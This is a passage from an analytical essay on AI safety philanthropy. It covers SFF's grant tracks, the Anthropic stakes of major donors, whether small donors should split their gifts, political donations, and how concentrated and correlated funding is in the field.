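Nine of the twelve Recommenders let SFF publish their names. Four of them served on the Main Track: Nate Soares, MIRI's president; Malo Bourgon, its chief executive; Nathan Labenz, who hosts a podcast about AI; and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies catastrophic risks at Cambridge. Mowshowitz served on the Freedom Track with Nell Watson, who works on AI ethics and technical standards. The Fairness Track consisted of the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, the AI researcher Bálint Gyevnár, and Irene Solaiman, who works on policy at Hugging Face.

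This is a wide range by the standards of AI safety funding, from people who expect superintelligence to kill everyone to people who mainly study harms that AI already causes.

MIRI's row is hard to interpret because two of MIRI's leaders were on the Main Track. If the 2021 conflict-of-interest rule still applied in 2025, those two, a third of the track, could not have directed any money to MIRI, however much they believed in its campaign.

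This affects any comparison of how the tracks treated advocacy. Five recipients plainly campaign or lobby for limits on AI: MIRI, the AI Policy Institute, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode and the Secure AI Project. They received 23% of the Freedom Track's money and 10% of the Main Track's. This gap may not reflect a difference of opinion about strategy, because the two tracks gave similar amounts to the four recipients other than MIRI, $1.65 million and $1.45 million.

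### How far the tracks agreed

For 51 of the 88 grants, a single track supplied more than 80% of the money. Those 51 grants came to $16.53 million, or 48% of the total. The Freedom Track was the main source for 31 of them, the Main Track for 17 and the Fairness Track for three. The 80% threshold is arbitrary, and several large grants fall just below it. With a threshold of 70%, the grants funded mainly by one track make up 62% of the total money.

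Another way to measure agreement between the Main and Freedom Tracks is to take the smaller of their two contributions to each recipient and add up those amounts. Identical choices would give a sum close to $14 million. The actual sum is $4.51 million, a little under a third of what either track directed.

The Main and Freedom Tracks differed most clearly over biosecurity. The Main Track gave $2.18 million to SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA, and its host, SecureBio. The Freedom Track gave the two of them $77,000. The tracks agreed much more about Palisade Research, which demonstrates dangerous behaviour by AI systems, and the AI Policy Institute, which commissions polls about AI.

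The Fairness Track differed more, giving nothing to any of the eight largest recipients. Nearly two-thirds of its money went to six recipients, among them GovAI, the AI & Democracy Foundation and research groups at Cornell, Oxford and Berkeley. But it directed only 5% of the round's money, so its choices had little effect on the overall allocation.

Only six recipients received money from all three tracks and the Synthetic Mean: METR, FAR.AI, the Oxford China Policy Lab, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, Forethought Research and CivAI. Together they received $3.67 million, 11% of the total.

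### What a zero means

These figures overstate the disagreement, because a track may give nothing to a project that its members like. Suppose two Recommenders agree about a project and draw the same curve for it, but one of them prefers several other applicants. By the time she has funded those, the other Recommender's money may have met the project's most urgent needs. Another dollar would then do less good there than elsewhere, so she gives the project nothing.

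GovAI's row probably contains a zero of this kind. The Main Track gave it nothing, yet it received more from the Synthetic Mean than from all the tracks combined. Six of the twelve people included in that average were on the Main Track. Most likely, many Recommenders thought fairly well of GovAI but few put it at the top of their lists. FAR.AI is an even clearer example, with $676,000 from the Synthetic Mean and $243,000 from the tracks. Together, FAR.AI, GovAI and the Tarbell Center received 42% of the money allocated through the Synthetic Mean.

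A zero may also mean that nobody on the track looked closely at the application. According to the staff reply, each Recommender in 2026 had to form an opinion on only 50 applications, and the required workload was the same as in 2025 apart from some extra skimming. If three people each picked 50 of 120 applications at random, about one application in five would get no reader. Recommenders don't pick at random, and they divide up the work, but a track of three can easily miss applications that a track of six would find.

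Some applicants that received nothing came close to getting a grant. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's simulation of an extra $5 million, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI would have received $360,000 and Manifold for Charity $580,000, though neither is on the main list. MIRI would have received only $30,000 more, so its supporters seem to have already given it nearly as much as they thought it could use well.

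A zero in the table may also mean that a Recommender thought a group was good but left it to an outside funder such as Good Ventures. *SFF is very suboptimal* argues that Recommenders do this too rarely, partly because the software doesn't draw their attention to what other funders will pay for. If this is right, we should be as wary of some of the positive numbers as of the zeros.

The curves may not match what Recommenders believe. The author describes an experienced Recommender in 2026 whose curves implied that no applicant could use more than $1.7 million. After the author objected, the Recommender raised the limit for some applicants. Another participant, who thought they might be that Recommender, replied that the figure made more sense in context but agreed with the rest of the criticism.

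The 2025 figures also include matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if the recipient raises money elsewhere. The algorithm favored applicants who accepted such terms, because it counted the good the outside money would do. Pledges made up $1.392 million of MIRI's $1.607 million and nearly all of PIBBSS's grant, while SecureDNA had none. The Freedom Track's largest sums therefore partly reflect the terms applicants chose.

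### The grants that Recommenders disowned

Public objections are better evidence of conflict than zeros are. In 2025, at least two Recommenders publicly disavowed the grant to Ovelle Bio, a company trying to grow human eggs from stem cells. The company was still due to receive $667,000, with $559,000 from the Main Track and $108,000 from the Synthetic Mean, which is the average of everyone's curves.

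SFF doesn't publish the reasons for such objections. The critics may have thought the work harmful, or they may only have wanted not to be publicly associated with it.

The grant to Ovelle is also hard to reconcile with the one to the AI Futures Project, which received most of its money from the same track. The AI Futures Project is known for a scenario in which AI overtakes people within a few years. Anyone who hopes that reproductive technology will eventually produce people better able to cope with AI must wait decades for those people to be born and grow up. The two grants are compatible only if AI arrives later than in that scenario, or if somebody delays it.

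The only other grant with a public objection was $30,000 for Zig Zag Technology, all from the Freedom Track. Together the two grants made up 2% of the round. This suggests Recommenders more often find each other's choices poor value than harmful, although some probably keep quiet to avoid embarrassing a colleague or an applicant.

### The 2026 round and its new themes

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) planned to announce its main 2026 recommendations in September and those of the three theme rounds by the end of November. No list from the main round had appeared by early October, so it is too early to say whether the grants are spread differently from those in 2025. SFF did plan to divide the money differently. It expected to distribute $20–40 million, with 30% of it ($6–12 million) for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, whereas everything outside AI and biosecurity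 received about 7% in 2025.

The theme rounds' final share may be smaller. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, every main round from late 2022 to 2024 paid out more than its highest estimate, and the 2025 round went about 75% over. If the 2026 main round also goes about 75% over and the theme rounds keep to their maximum, the themes will get about 20%.

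The organisers' general reason for the theme rounds is that they want to support kinds of work that earlier rounds tended to pass over, and that they consider an ethos of compassion necessary for a good future. They also give a reason for each theme:

- Carbon emissions are an effect of industry on the environment that people can already measure, and AI could either speed up clean energy or increase the demand for power.
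- SFF is highly confident that animals are sentient, and it thinks the way people treat animals now may influence how AI systems treat sentient beings later.
- Human enhancement, especially of intelligence, might let people keep pace with AI instead of being replaced by it.

SFF mentions AI in all three reasons, but the climate and animal rounds also accept work unrelated to it. None of the reasons includes an estimate that the next dollar would do more good there than in the main round. SFF is making room for causes that its usual evaluators seldom choose, much as Open Philanthropy did when it set aside money for "straightforward charity".

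The arrangement also removes some potential objectors. In 2025, the Vitalism Charity Project, which campaigns for longer lives, competed with AI safety groups and received $213,000 from the Freedom Track and $7,000 from the Main Track. In the enhancement round, only Recommenders chosen for their expertise in enhancement would evaluate a similar applicant. A Speculator can also move an application from the main round to a theme round if its chances look better there.

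When the 2026 results come out, a change in the spread won't show that opinions in the field have shifted, because SFF changes its Recommenders from year to year and has also been changing which applicants are eligible. The 2026 Main Track Recommenders include Shapira, who hosts a podcast called *Doom Debates*. *SFF is very suboptimal* reports new and confusing policies meant to keep SFF from funding many "advocacy" projects. The five campaigning and lobbying groups received $4.9 million in 2025, or 14% of the round, and such policies could reduce that share even if every Recommender wanted to increase it.

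## How individual donors build their portfolios

Jaan Tallinn provides most of the money in SFF's rounds, but about half of his philanthropy doesn't appear on SFF's list of grants. He also owns shares in AI companies whose prospects his grants may help or hurt. For very rich donors like him, the sharpest conflict is often between their gifts and their investments. Donors with a few thousand dollars face the more basic choice of whether to split the money at all.

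### Tallinn's priorities and his shares

Tallinn's published list of priorities includes six restrictions on AI: speed limits, veto committees, off-switches, certification of data centres, laws that make developers liable for harm, and labelling rules. The other five priorities are constructive: AI that assists human intelligence, healthcare technology, work on what he calls positive moralities, safety specifications for AI, and controls built into the hardware. One critic told him publicly that the restrictions were too soft to put real pressure on AI companies, and that he should fund local coalitions against new data centres. Tallinn answered that the list was more than a year old and badly needed an update.

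He also led Anthropic's first big funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. Äripäev's *Jaan Tallinna rahaga AI-firma väärtus kasvas 183 miljardini* (2025) puts the company's valuation in that round at $623 million, while NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity* puts it at about $461 million. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at roughly $1.5 trillion.

Tallinn has not disclosed the size of his stake in Anthropic, although Mint's *Who is Jaan Tallinn?* suggests that it could bring him tens of billions of dollars. He told Estonian reporters that several later funding rounds had considerably diluted the holding of his investment firm, Metaplanet. Shapira's description of him as one of Anthropic's largest shareholders is therefore hard to check. But even 1% of the company would have been worth about $15 billion at the offer price, more than 400 times what SFF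 recommended in 2025. In 2024, Äripäev estimated his entire fortune at €474 million.

Tallinn says his policy is, roughly, to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He gives three reasons. Well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money, so if he had declined to invest in Anthropic, venture capitalists would probably have funded it from the start. He can give more away when he is richer. And his giving is needed more if AI advances quickly, which is also when his shares do well.

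The third reason is that the shares could act as a kind of insurance. As an invented example, suppose fast and slow AI progress are equally likely. AI shares turn $1 million into $6 million if progress is fast and into nothing if it is slow, while an ordinary fund turns it into $3 million either way. Both have an expected payout of $3 million. But if each $1 million donated does 2 units of good when progress is fast and 1 unit when it is slow, the expected good is 0.5 × 6 × 2 = 6 units from the AI shares and 0.5 × 3 × 2 + 0.5 × 3 × 1 = 4.5 units from the ordinary fund.

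The advantage depends on selling in time. If progress is so fast that the donor can sell only half the shares before the money stops being useful, the shares are worth 3 units, and the ordinary fund would have been the better choice. Tallinn has called illiquidity a big constraint on his philanthropy and says the policy doesn't work well if powerful AI is very close.

It also depends on the investment doing little harm. In the example, 1.5 units of damage from helping the company would cancel the gain. Tallinn thinks Anthropic would have raised as much without him, perhaps on better terms, though he allows that pointing to investors who shared its concerns may have helped it recruit at first. The computer scientist Wei Dai turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic because he didn't want to signal approval of its plans, get personally involved in something he thought increased the risk,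 or become biased in the company's favour. Tallinn discussed the question with Soares and Yudkowsky around the time he invested, and the worry about signalling approval made him hesitate. He doesn't think the world would obviously be better if he had declined.

He has also said that he is always a small investor in AI companies because he tries not to speed them up. That is hard to reconcile with leading Anthropic's round. NDTV Profit cites a CNBC report, based on people familiar with the investment, that he didn't expect it to make a profit. If so, he can't have invested in 2021 mainly to give away the proceeds, and the case for investing then rested mostly on Anthropic being safer than its rivals.

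Even so, owning the shares and funding the restrictions is fairly coherent. If governments impose a halt, his shares will lose value when his money is less urgently needed. If they don't, he will have more to spend on the alternatives. But he also stands to gain financially if some of his own grants fail, which is a reason to let other people choose them, as he largely does through SFF.

### Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic

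Dustin Moskovitz invested in the same round and was a non-voting observer on Anthropic's board. His stake was expected to be worth billions when the company went public, according to a New York Times article excerpted in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026). Moskovitz told the newspaper, "Cari and I invested in Anthropic to promote safety". He has also written on social media that he worries Anthropic, and AI in general, is moving too fast for society to control.

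Moskovitz's explanation is simpler than Tallinn's because it treats the investment itself as lab engagement and doesn't rely on the profits. It is also easier to test, since a board observer can ask questions and object, and someone could in principle find out whether Moskovitz changed any decision at the company. The same question applied to Karnofsky's seat on OpenAI's board, and Moskovitz's worries suggest that he isn't satisfied with the result.

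Moskovitz and Tuna have since donated their stake, so they no longer profit personally when Anthropic does well, which removes the most direct conflict of interest. But if the shares went to a charity that funds AI safety grants, the charity's budget would still grow when Anthropic's share price rose and shrink if a campaign against the company succeeded.

### Buterin's gift to the Future of Life Institute

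In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made one of the largest gifts in the field. The creators of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, had sent him half of all its coins to promote it, and he gave some of them to the Future of Life Institute. The institute's accounts valued the gift at about $665 million, but the institute probably received much less in cash, because selling that many coins would have pushed down their price.

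Buterin no longer agrees with how the institute works, even though his money made that kind of work possible. CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety* reports his warning that big political campaigns about AI could lead to authoritarian outcomes or a worldwide backlash.

Buterin could do little about the institute's change of direction by then. A donor who renews a grant every year can stop when a charity changes direction, but Buterin had given the institute enough to run campaigns for years without asking him again. That independence is valuable if the institute's judgement is good, since no single funder can silence it, but harmful if Buterin is right about the backlash.

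### The case for giving to one charity

A gift of a few thousand dollars won't change how much a charity needs the next dollar. Diminishing returns, the usual reason to split a budget, therefore hardly apply. The economist Steven Landsburg made this argument in the online magazine *Slate* in 1997. If CARE, which fights poverty, is the best place for a donor's first $100, it is still the best place for the second $100, because the first gift has not noticeably reduced world hunger.

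Take a research group and a campaign that each have a budget of $2 million. Suppose returns are logarithmic, as in the formula for dividing a budget between worldviews, and that the donor's best guess, after allowing for all doubts, is that the next dollar does 10% more good at the research group. A gift of *r* to research and *c* to the campaign, in millions of dollars, then adds

1.1 ln(1 + r/2) + ln(1 + c/2).

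The research group remains the better use of the donor's money until its funding is 10% above its original budget, which takes $200,000. The donor should give to the campaign only after that.

| Amount to give | Best division | Good lost by giving everything to research | Good lost by splitting equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | All to research | None | 4.5% |
| $200,000 | All to research | None | 2.3% |
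| $1.5 million | $881,000 to research, $619,000 to the campaign | 8.3% | 0.4% |

So the argument is right about small gifts, but it matters little when the donor can hardly tell the two groups apart. A donor who splits $5,000 equally here loses as much good as if they had given $225 less. If the research group were three times as good as the other, splitting equally would waste a third of the gift.

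### Reasons to split anyway

The philosopher James Snowden examined the question in a 2019 book chapter, "Should We Give to More Than One Charity?" One possible reason to split donations is a dislike of risk. But splitting $5,000 among several charities barely reduces the risk to the world, since that is only 0.0005% of what Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. A donor who wants the field to be well balanced should give everything to whichever strategy the large funders neglect most.

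Moral uncertainty has much the same effect as uncertainty about facts if the donor responds by maximising expected value. The donor weights each charity by the chance that the values behind it are right, and the charity with the highest total is still the best place for every dollar. A donor who instead thinks they should give a share of their money to each moral view they find plausible can follow the property rights approach, even with $50. In the example, this would reduce the good they could do by at most a few percent, unless one charity looks far better than the other.

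Giving can also teach the donor something, because a person who has paid for a project may read its reports more closely and notice when it fails. This is a good reason to send a second charity $100, but not half the money. In the example, moving $100 from research to the campaign reduces the good the gift does by less than 0.2%, so it is worth doing if it improves next year's decision even slightly. Most charities also let people join their mailing list without donating.

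The best objection to giving to one charity is that small donors don't act alone. In 2025, Longview Philanthropy raised $1.5 million from 2,171 people for its public Emerging Challenges Fund, an average of about $690 each. No single donor gave enough to noticeably reduce the good that the next dollar would do, but together they did. If all 2,171 had followed the reasoning above and given directly to the research group, they would have done 8.3% less good than with the best split in the table.

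Each of them could have divided their own $690 in the right proportions, but it would have worked just as well for some to give only to research and others only to the campaign. If donors can see what each group has raised so far, they don't need to agree on a plan, because later donors will switch to the campaign once research is far enough ahead. The group argument therefore supports splitting mainly when many similar people give at the same time without knowing what the others are giving to. A pooled fund solves that problem by letting one set of grantmakers divide the total.

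Finally, some charities need money from outside their usual backers. A group that criticises AI companies may hesitate to offend donors whose wealth depends on those companies. American tax law also favours charities with many donors. To avoid the stricter rules for private foundations, a charity usually has to get at least a third of its support from the public, and gifts from any one person count towards that third only up to 2% of the charity's total support. A thousand gifts of $500 can therefore help a charity meet the requirement more than a single gift of $500,000.

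This can change which charity a small donor should choose, but it rarely changes how many. If outside money is worth twice as much to a campaign as money from its main backer, the campaign may move to the top of the donor's list, and the donor should then give it the whole gift. Splitting helps only if a charity needs a large number of supporters, for example to show a legislator that many people care.

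### How donors and their guides choose

In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, a guide for donors, Mowshowitz groups organisations by kind of work, with separate lists for policy and for alignment research. He urges donors to choose a strategy using their own theory of how their money might help instead of copying his. The guide therefore suits donors who already have a view about whether alignment is tractable. It describes each charity well but gives other donors little help in choosing between research and a campaign.

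Donors to pooled funds leave the choice of grants to the fund's managers, and the funds open to them depend on how much they can give. Longview Philanthropy's public fund made six grants in 2025, all for policy or research. The policy grants included support for training people for government and for bringing Americans and Chinese together to discuss AI and arms control. Longview's private funds for larger donors report only to those donors, so they can support riskier or confidential projects. Its AI team also considers American policy advocacy underfunded and has supported it. Small donors who delegate to Longview are therefore likely to get a more conventional portfolio than larger donors.

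One reader publicly endorsed Longview's private AI fund because they expected it to find charities where another dollar would do a lot of good. The reader did not endorse Longview's fund for digital sentience, the question of whether AI systems can have experiences that matter morally. They thought the best work would start with what could go wrong in the very long run and reason backwards, and feared that the fund would recruit people to study whether today's systems are conscious. The fund's manager replied that he shared the long-term goal but thought broad research and recruitment were among the best ways to reach it. They disagreed about whether newcomers would end up working on the right problem.

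In October 2025, the alignment researcher Eric Neyman urged people worried about AI to consider donating to the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law on the safety of frontier AI. Neyman does technical research, so he was recommending donations to work outside his own field.

### What political donations can buy

American charities that offer donors a tax deduction can publish research, teach and do limited lobbying, but the law forbids them to support or oppose candidates. Another type of non-profit, the 501(c)(4), can lobby without that limit and do some election work, but its donors normally get no deduction. Money for a candidate has to come from individuals or political committees.

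For the 2025–26 elections, one person can give a candidate for Congress up to $3,500 each for the primary and general elections. These limits make small donors unusually important, because Moskovitz, who could fund a research group many times over, can give a candidate no more than a moderately well-paid engineer can. Foreign citizens without permanent residence in the United States can't give at all, which would normally exclude an Estonian such as Tallinn. Rich Americans can still give unlimited sums to "super PACs", committees that campaign for or against candidates but may not coordinate with them.

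Donations to candidates aren't tax-deductible, so a donor who deducts charitable gifts at a rate of 35% can send a charity about $5,400 for the same personal cost as $3,500 to a candidate. The donation to the candidate therefore has to do over 50% more good per dollar to be the better choice. Candidate donations of more than $200 also go on the public record under the donor's name, which may hurt someone who later wants a job in a government run by the other party. If people worried about AI give mostly to one party, the other may come to see AI safety as its opponents' cause.

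### Early money and gaps

Small donors mostly have to predict where large funders will give, because a large funder can change the value of the next dollar on its own. In December 2025 Jeff Kaufman, who directs a project for detecting new pathogens at SecureBio, considered how a large increase in donations from Anthropic's staff would affect his own giving. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*, he concluded that if a lot of money is about to reach the charities a donor cares about, the donor's dollars are worth more before it arrives. With logarithmic returns, doubling a charity's funding halves the value of the next dollar, so a donor who waits until after the doubling would need twice the savings to break even.

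Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, so Kaufman's argument still applied after the company went public. But it is weaker for small donors who favour a halt if the new donors would rather not fund campaigns against their own employer. In that case, research groups will soon have plenty of money while the campaigns remain short of it, so these small donors have less reason to hurry and more reason to expect that their money will still be needed later.

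The same forecast also counts against Tallinn's policy. His Anthropic shares pay out when many other people who want to fund AI safety become rich for the same reason, so his money arrives when an extra dollar is least useful.

Small donors can also help by funding projects before larger funders do. Manifund (2026) gives the example of Timaeus, which started as a six-month research project in August 2023 with $143,000 from people who give out money through Manifund. SFF added $455,000 that autumn, and Coefficient Giving made two grants totalling $3.5 million in 2025. The following year Timaeus merged into Resolution, which received the $160 million grant. If a fifth of that grant, or $32 million, reflects the value of Timaeus, that is about 53 times the roughly $600,000 Timaeus raised in 2023. By this estimate, Manifund's first $143,000 "grew" to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million its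 regranting programme has spent in total.

The multiple reflects how much another funder later paid, which is a poor measure of how much good the work did. Manifund also picked the case after it had succeeded, and it has an interest in making early grants look attractive. A fair test would include every small project that got early money and then failed. Jesse Hoogland, who founded Timaeus, offers more convincing evidence. He says the early money let the research start months sooner.

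A small gift can also end up replacing money that a large funder would have given. Suppose a donor gives $5,000 to a group, and there is an 80% chance that Coefficient Giving will fill whatever gap remains. On average, $4,000 of the gift saves Coefficient Giving money, which it can spend on the next project on its list. That may still do good, but it supports a strategy that Coefficient Giving's staff chose. A donor who disagrees with them has more influence when funding work they can't or won't fund, such as a candidate's campaign or a project too new for them to have noticed.

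Manifund complains of "funder chicken", in which each funder waits for another to pay. One commenter suggested that large funders should repay the small ones who funded a project first. For example, a small funder with $1 million a year might give a new group $50,000. If Coefficient Giving later granted the group $500,000, the first $50,000 of that would go back to the small funder. This would give small funders a reason to seek out projects they expected Coefficient Giving to like, instead of avoiding them. It would not encourage them to back projects they thought were good but Coefficient Giving was likely to reject.

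## How concentrated the money is, and what correlation between bets means

Small donors try to predict Coefficient Giving's grants because it gives more to AI safety than all other funders combined. If its staff make a mistake, or its donors stop giving, many groups suffer at once. But this concentration doesn't determine how many strategies get funded, because one dominant donor can back many and dozens of donors can all back the same one.

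### What each funder gives

Manifund estimates how much each AI safety funder gave in 2025 and will give in 2026. The table lists these estimates as of November 1, 2026, in millions of dollars, and adds each funder's share of the total.

| Funder | 2025 | Share | 2026, expected | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 72.2% | 1,000 | 54.0% |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0 | 250 | 13.5% |
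| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 10.6% | 200 | 10.8% |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 5.3% | 100 | 5.4% |
| Astralis Foundation | No estimate | – | 100 | 5.4% |
| SFF | 35 | 6.2% | 64 | 3.5% |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 0 | 45 | 2.4% |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 2.6% | 40 | 2.2% |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 1.8% | 20 | 1.1% |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 0 | 11 | 0.6% |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | No estimate | – | 10 | 0.5% |
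| Manifund | 6 | 1.1% | 8 | 0.4% |
| Transformative AI Fund | 1.2 | 0.2% | 4 | 0.2% |
| Total | 566 | 100% | 1,852 | 100% |

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squared shares. For 2025 this is 0.722² + 0.106² + 0.062² + 0.053² + …, or about 0.54. For 2026 it is about 0.33. If n funders provide equal amounts, the index is 1/n, so dividing 1 by the index gives an equivalent number of equal funders, which is 1.8 for 2025 and 3.0 for 2026. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated when its index is above 0.18, which is equivalent to between five and six equal companies.

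The index falls even though Coefficient Giving more than doubles its giving, because the other funders' combined total rises more than fivefold, from $157 million to $852 million. Much of that rise is uncertain. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million of grants for what it calls AI resilience, but it had not published a list of them by November. Without the foundation, the 2026 index would be 0.42, equivalent to 2.4 funders of equal size.

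Other rows are uncertain too. Manifund got $409 million by adding up two of Coefficient Giving's public funds, but Coefficient Giving reports $351 million for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding. Using $351 million would make the 2025 index 0.50, equivalent to two equal funders. For Longview, a running total on its website rose from $89 million to $266 million in half a year, and Manifund at first doubled that rise to get about $350 million for 2026. The current figure of $200 million is a target from hiring materials that Longview has since taken down. Using $350 million instead would lower the 2026 index to 0.30, equivalent to 3.3 equal funders.

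Coefficient Giving's $1 billion also consists of commitments, some of which grantees will spend over two or three years. Its share of what the field can spend in 2026 may therefore be smaller than its share of the table's total.

### Missing money and double counting

The table leaves out some funders. The Future of Life Institute made eight grants worth $7.1 million in 2025, but including them would lower that year's index only to 0.53. A table of grants would not include the institute's spending on its own campaigns. Governments also pay for research. In October 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia committed computing power it valued at $250 million, over five years, to British research on the safety and security of AI agents.

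AI companies also employ many safety researchers. Counting their salaries would make the field look much less dependent on philanthropists, but groups that campaign against those companies can't apply for that money.

Each applicant can approach only some of the funders. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) gives the example of conservative groups whose work on AI policy might be valuable but may not suit Good Ventures. For a group that cannot get money from Coefficient Giving, the 2025 index falls to 0.25, equivalent to about four equal funders. The index falls because the remaining funders divide a smaller pool more evenly, but the group is worse off because it cannot get 72% of the money.

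Counting only published grants would give a very different picture. Coefficient Giving's two public funds list $287 million of grants for 2026 so far, less than a third of the expected total. According to Manifund, the database omits the grants to Resolution, Redwood Research and Jacob Tsimerman's institute.

The table also counts some dollars twice. About $2 million from the Long-Term Future Fund went into the first Lightcone Commons round, and Manifund includes that money in the rows for both Lightcone Commons and the fund's successor, the Transformative AI Fund. Nearly 30% of the $5.9 million that moved through Manifund in 2025 came from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. These sums are too small to change the index much.

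Manifund's broader grants database, described in *Announcing Trace*, covered over 700 funders at its launch in August 2026 and over 800 by November. Manifund acknowledges that some of its totals are guesses, including most of what it records for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. A field with many funders can still depend on the largest one. Adding 700 funders to the 2026 column, each giving $100,000, would lower the index only from 0.33 to 0.31.

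### The donors behind the funders

Some rows of the table draw on the same fortune. By November 2026 SFF had published the results of its main round, which recommended $63.1 million. Tallinn is paying $34.1 million of that and Moskovitz $29.0 million. Almost half of the SFF row therefore comes from Moskovitz, whose fortune also pays for most of Coefficient Giving's work. He is also one of the funders of the first Lightcone Commons round.

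Regrouping the 2026 column by donor and treating all of Coefficient Giving's money as Moskovitz and Tuna's raises the index to 0.35. This somewhat overstates their share, because Coefficient Giving also directs other people's money. Berger reports that this amount more than doubled in 2025.

Moskovitz now gives through three procedures, each with different decision-makers. If Coefficient Giving's staff turn down a campaign, an SFF Recommender who favours it can still recommend that he fund it. Coefficient Giving also advises more than 20 individual donors on AI safety. If those donors follow its advice, several fortunes depend on the judgement of one organisation's staff. Concentration among donors therefore differs from concentration among decision-makers, and each carries a different risk.

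### Five grants and twenty grants

The correlation between bets is how much they tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose a funder makes five grants, each with a 20% chance of success. If the results are independent, all five fail with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the chance of at least one success is about 67%. If the five always succeed or fail together, that chance is only 20%. The expected number of successes is one in both cases.

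Most real portfolios lie somewhere in between, because grants share some premises. Say that all five grants pay for alignment research, and that there is a 50% chance that alignment is tractable in time. Each grant has a 40% chance of success if it is and none if it isn't, so each still has a 20% chance overall. The chance of at least one success is now

0.5 × (1 − 0.6⁵) ≈ 46%.

Twenty such grants would raise the chance of at least one success to just under 50%. Adding more could not raise it above 50%, because the shared premise has a 50% chance of being false. Twenty independent grants would have a 99% chance of at least one success.

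Adding a grant with the opposite premise gets past that limit. Suppose a campaign for a halt has a 40% chance of success if alignment is intractable and none otherwise. Two research grants have a 32% chance of at least one success, compared with 36% if they were independent. One research grant and the campaign have a 40% chance, because one of them can succeed whichever premise is true. The correlation coefficient runs from −1, for results that are always opposite, to 1, for results that are always the same. It is 0.25 for the two research grants and −0.25 for the research grant and the campaign.

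The same coefficient shows how little a long list of similar grants spreads the risk. Let each of n grants have variance σ², which measures how far its result tends to stray from the average, and let each pair have correlation ρ. The variance of the grants' average result is

(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

If the grants were independent, it would be σ²/n. The number of independent grants that would spread the risk equally well is therefore

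n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Twenty grants with a correlation (ρ) of 0.3 count for 20/6.7, or about three independent grants. A hundred such grants would count for 3.3, close to the maximum of 1/ρ. If the correlation fell to 0.1, the original 20 would count for 6.9. A funder who wants to spread risk therefore does better to look for grants with different premises than to add more of the same kind.

The correlation of 0.3 is an invented figure. Successes in AI safety are too rare and too hard to recognise for anyone to estimate the true correlation from past grants.

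### Why a risk-neutral funder should care

Correlation between grants doesn't change the expected number of successes, but it matters even to a risk-neutral funder because it can change the expected good done. If one working method of alignment would be enough, for example, a second adds little. Suppose the first success is worth 10 units and any further ones are worth nothing. If each grant has a 20% chance of success, five independent grants are worth 6.7 units on average, and five that succeed or fail together are worth 2.

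Correlation helps when a plan needs all of its grants to succeed. An international halt might need a draft treaty, a way to verify compliance, trained inspectors, public support and a government willing to propose it. If each has a 20% chance, the chance of getting all five is about 0.03% if they are independent and 20% if they succeed or fail together. A funder should therefore want low correlation between rival ways of reaching the same goal, but high correlation between the parts of a single plan.

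Correlation also reduces what a funder can learn. Karnofsky argues that ten failed long shots should make a foundation doubt its judgement, but this applies only if they were different kinds of long shot. If all ten rested on one premise, the funder learns little more than that the premise was false.

Unsteady funding also reduces how much good a group does. With logarithmic returns, a group whose budget is equally likely to be $1 million or $3 million has an average budget of $2 million, but on average it does only as much good as a group with a steady $1.73 million. The loss is probably greater when many groups are short of money at the same time. If only one research group shrinks, the others can hire its staff, but if they all shrink in the same year, many of those people will leave the field.

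### Money that moves together

Grants can be correlated in funding, when grantees gain or lose money together, or in outcomes, when their strategies succeed or fail together. Tallinn funded both MIRI and FAR.AI in 2025, despite their opposed premises. Both would lose money if he stopped giving, but if one turned out to be right about alignment, the other would probably be wrong.

No single donor dominates Astralis's pool, so its grantees could survive the loss of any one donor. But if giving more democracies a say would not make AI safer, the grants from its funding call on middle powers will all achieve less than the donors hoped.

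The table gives a rough idea of how much correlated funding the field has. If Coefficient Giving halved its AI safety grants in 2026, the total would fall by 27%. If SFF halved its own, the total would fall by less than 2%.

Correlated funding can also bring many groups more money at once. In a social media post quoted in *Eric Dalva's Quick takes*, Moskovitz confirmed that he and Tuna were "surging budgets in 2026 across all categories". Coefficient Giving is also increasing its grants for global health and farm animal welfare, so budgets for animal advocates and alignment researchers are rising together, even though the two groups have little in common besides their donors.

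Funders with separate fortunes can have correlated budgets. If investors lost confidence in AI, the OpenAI Foundation and Tallinn would both have less to give, because both own shares in AI companies. The Herfindahl index does not measure this correlation.

Coefficient Giving has partly protected itself from this. In October 2026 it announced that by default it and Good Ventures will keep no stake in the AI and biosecurity companies they invest in. The shares go to the Against Malaria Foundation, so policy grants can't affect the value of a stake the funder still holds. If those companies fail, malaria prevention bears the loss rather than the AI safety budget. The foundation says Coefficient Giving expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027.

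Grantees that try not to depend on one funder sometimes make their funding sources correlated. Many of Coefficient Giving's best grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any one source. Coefficient Giving notes that this can work like a match, because a dollar from another donor lets the group accept about a dollar more from Good Ventures. But if a group that keeps an even split between Good Ventures and its other donors loses $1 million from those donors, it may also have to turn down $1 million from Good Ventures.

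### How one funder's mistakes spread

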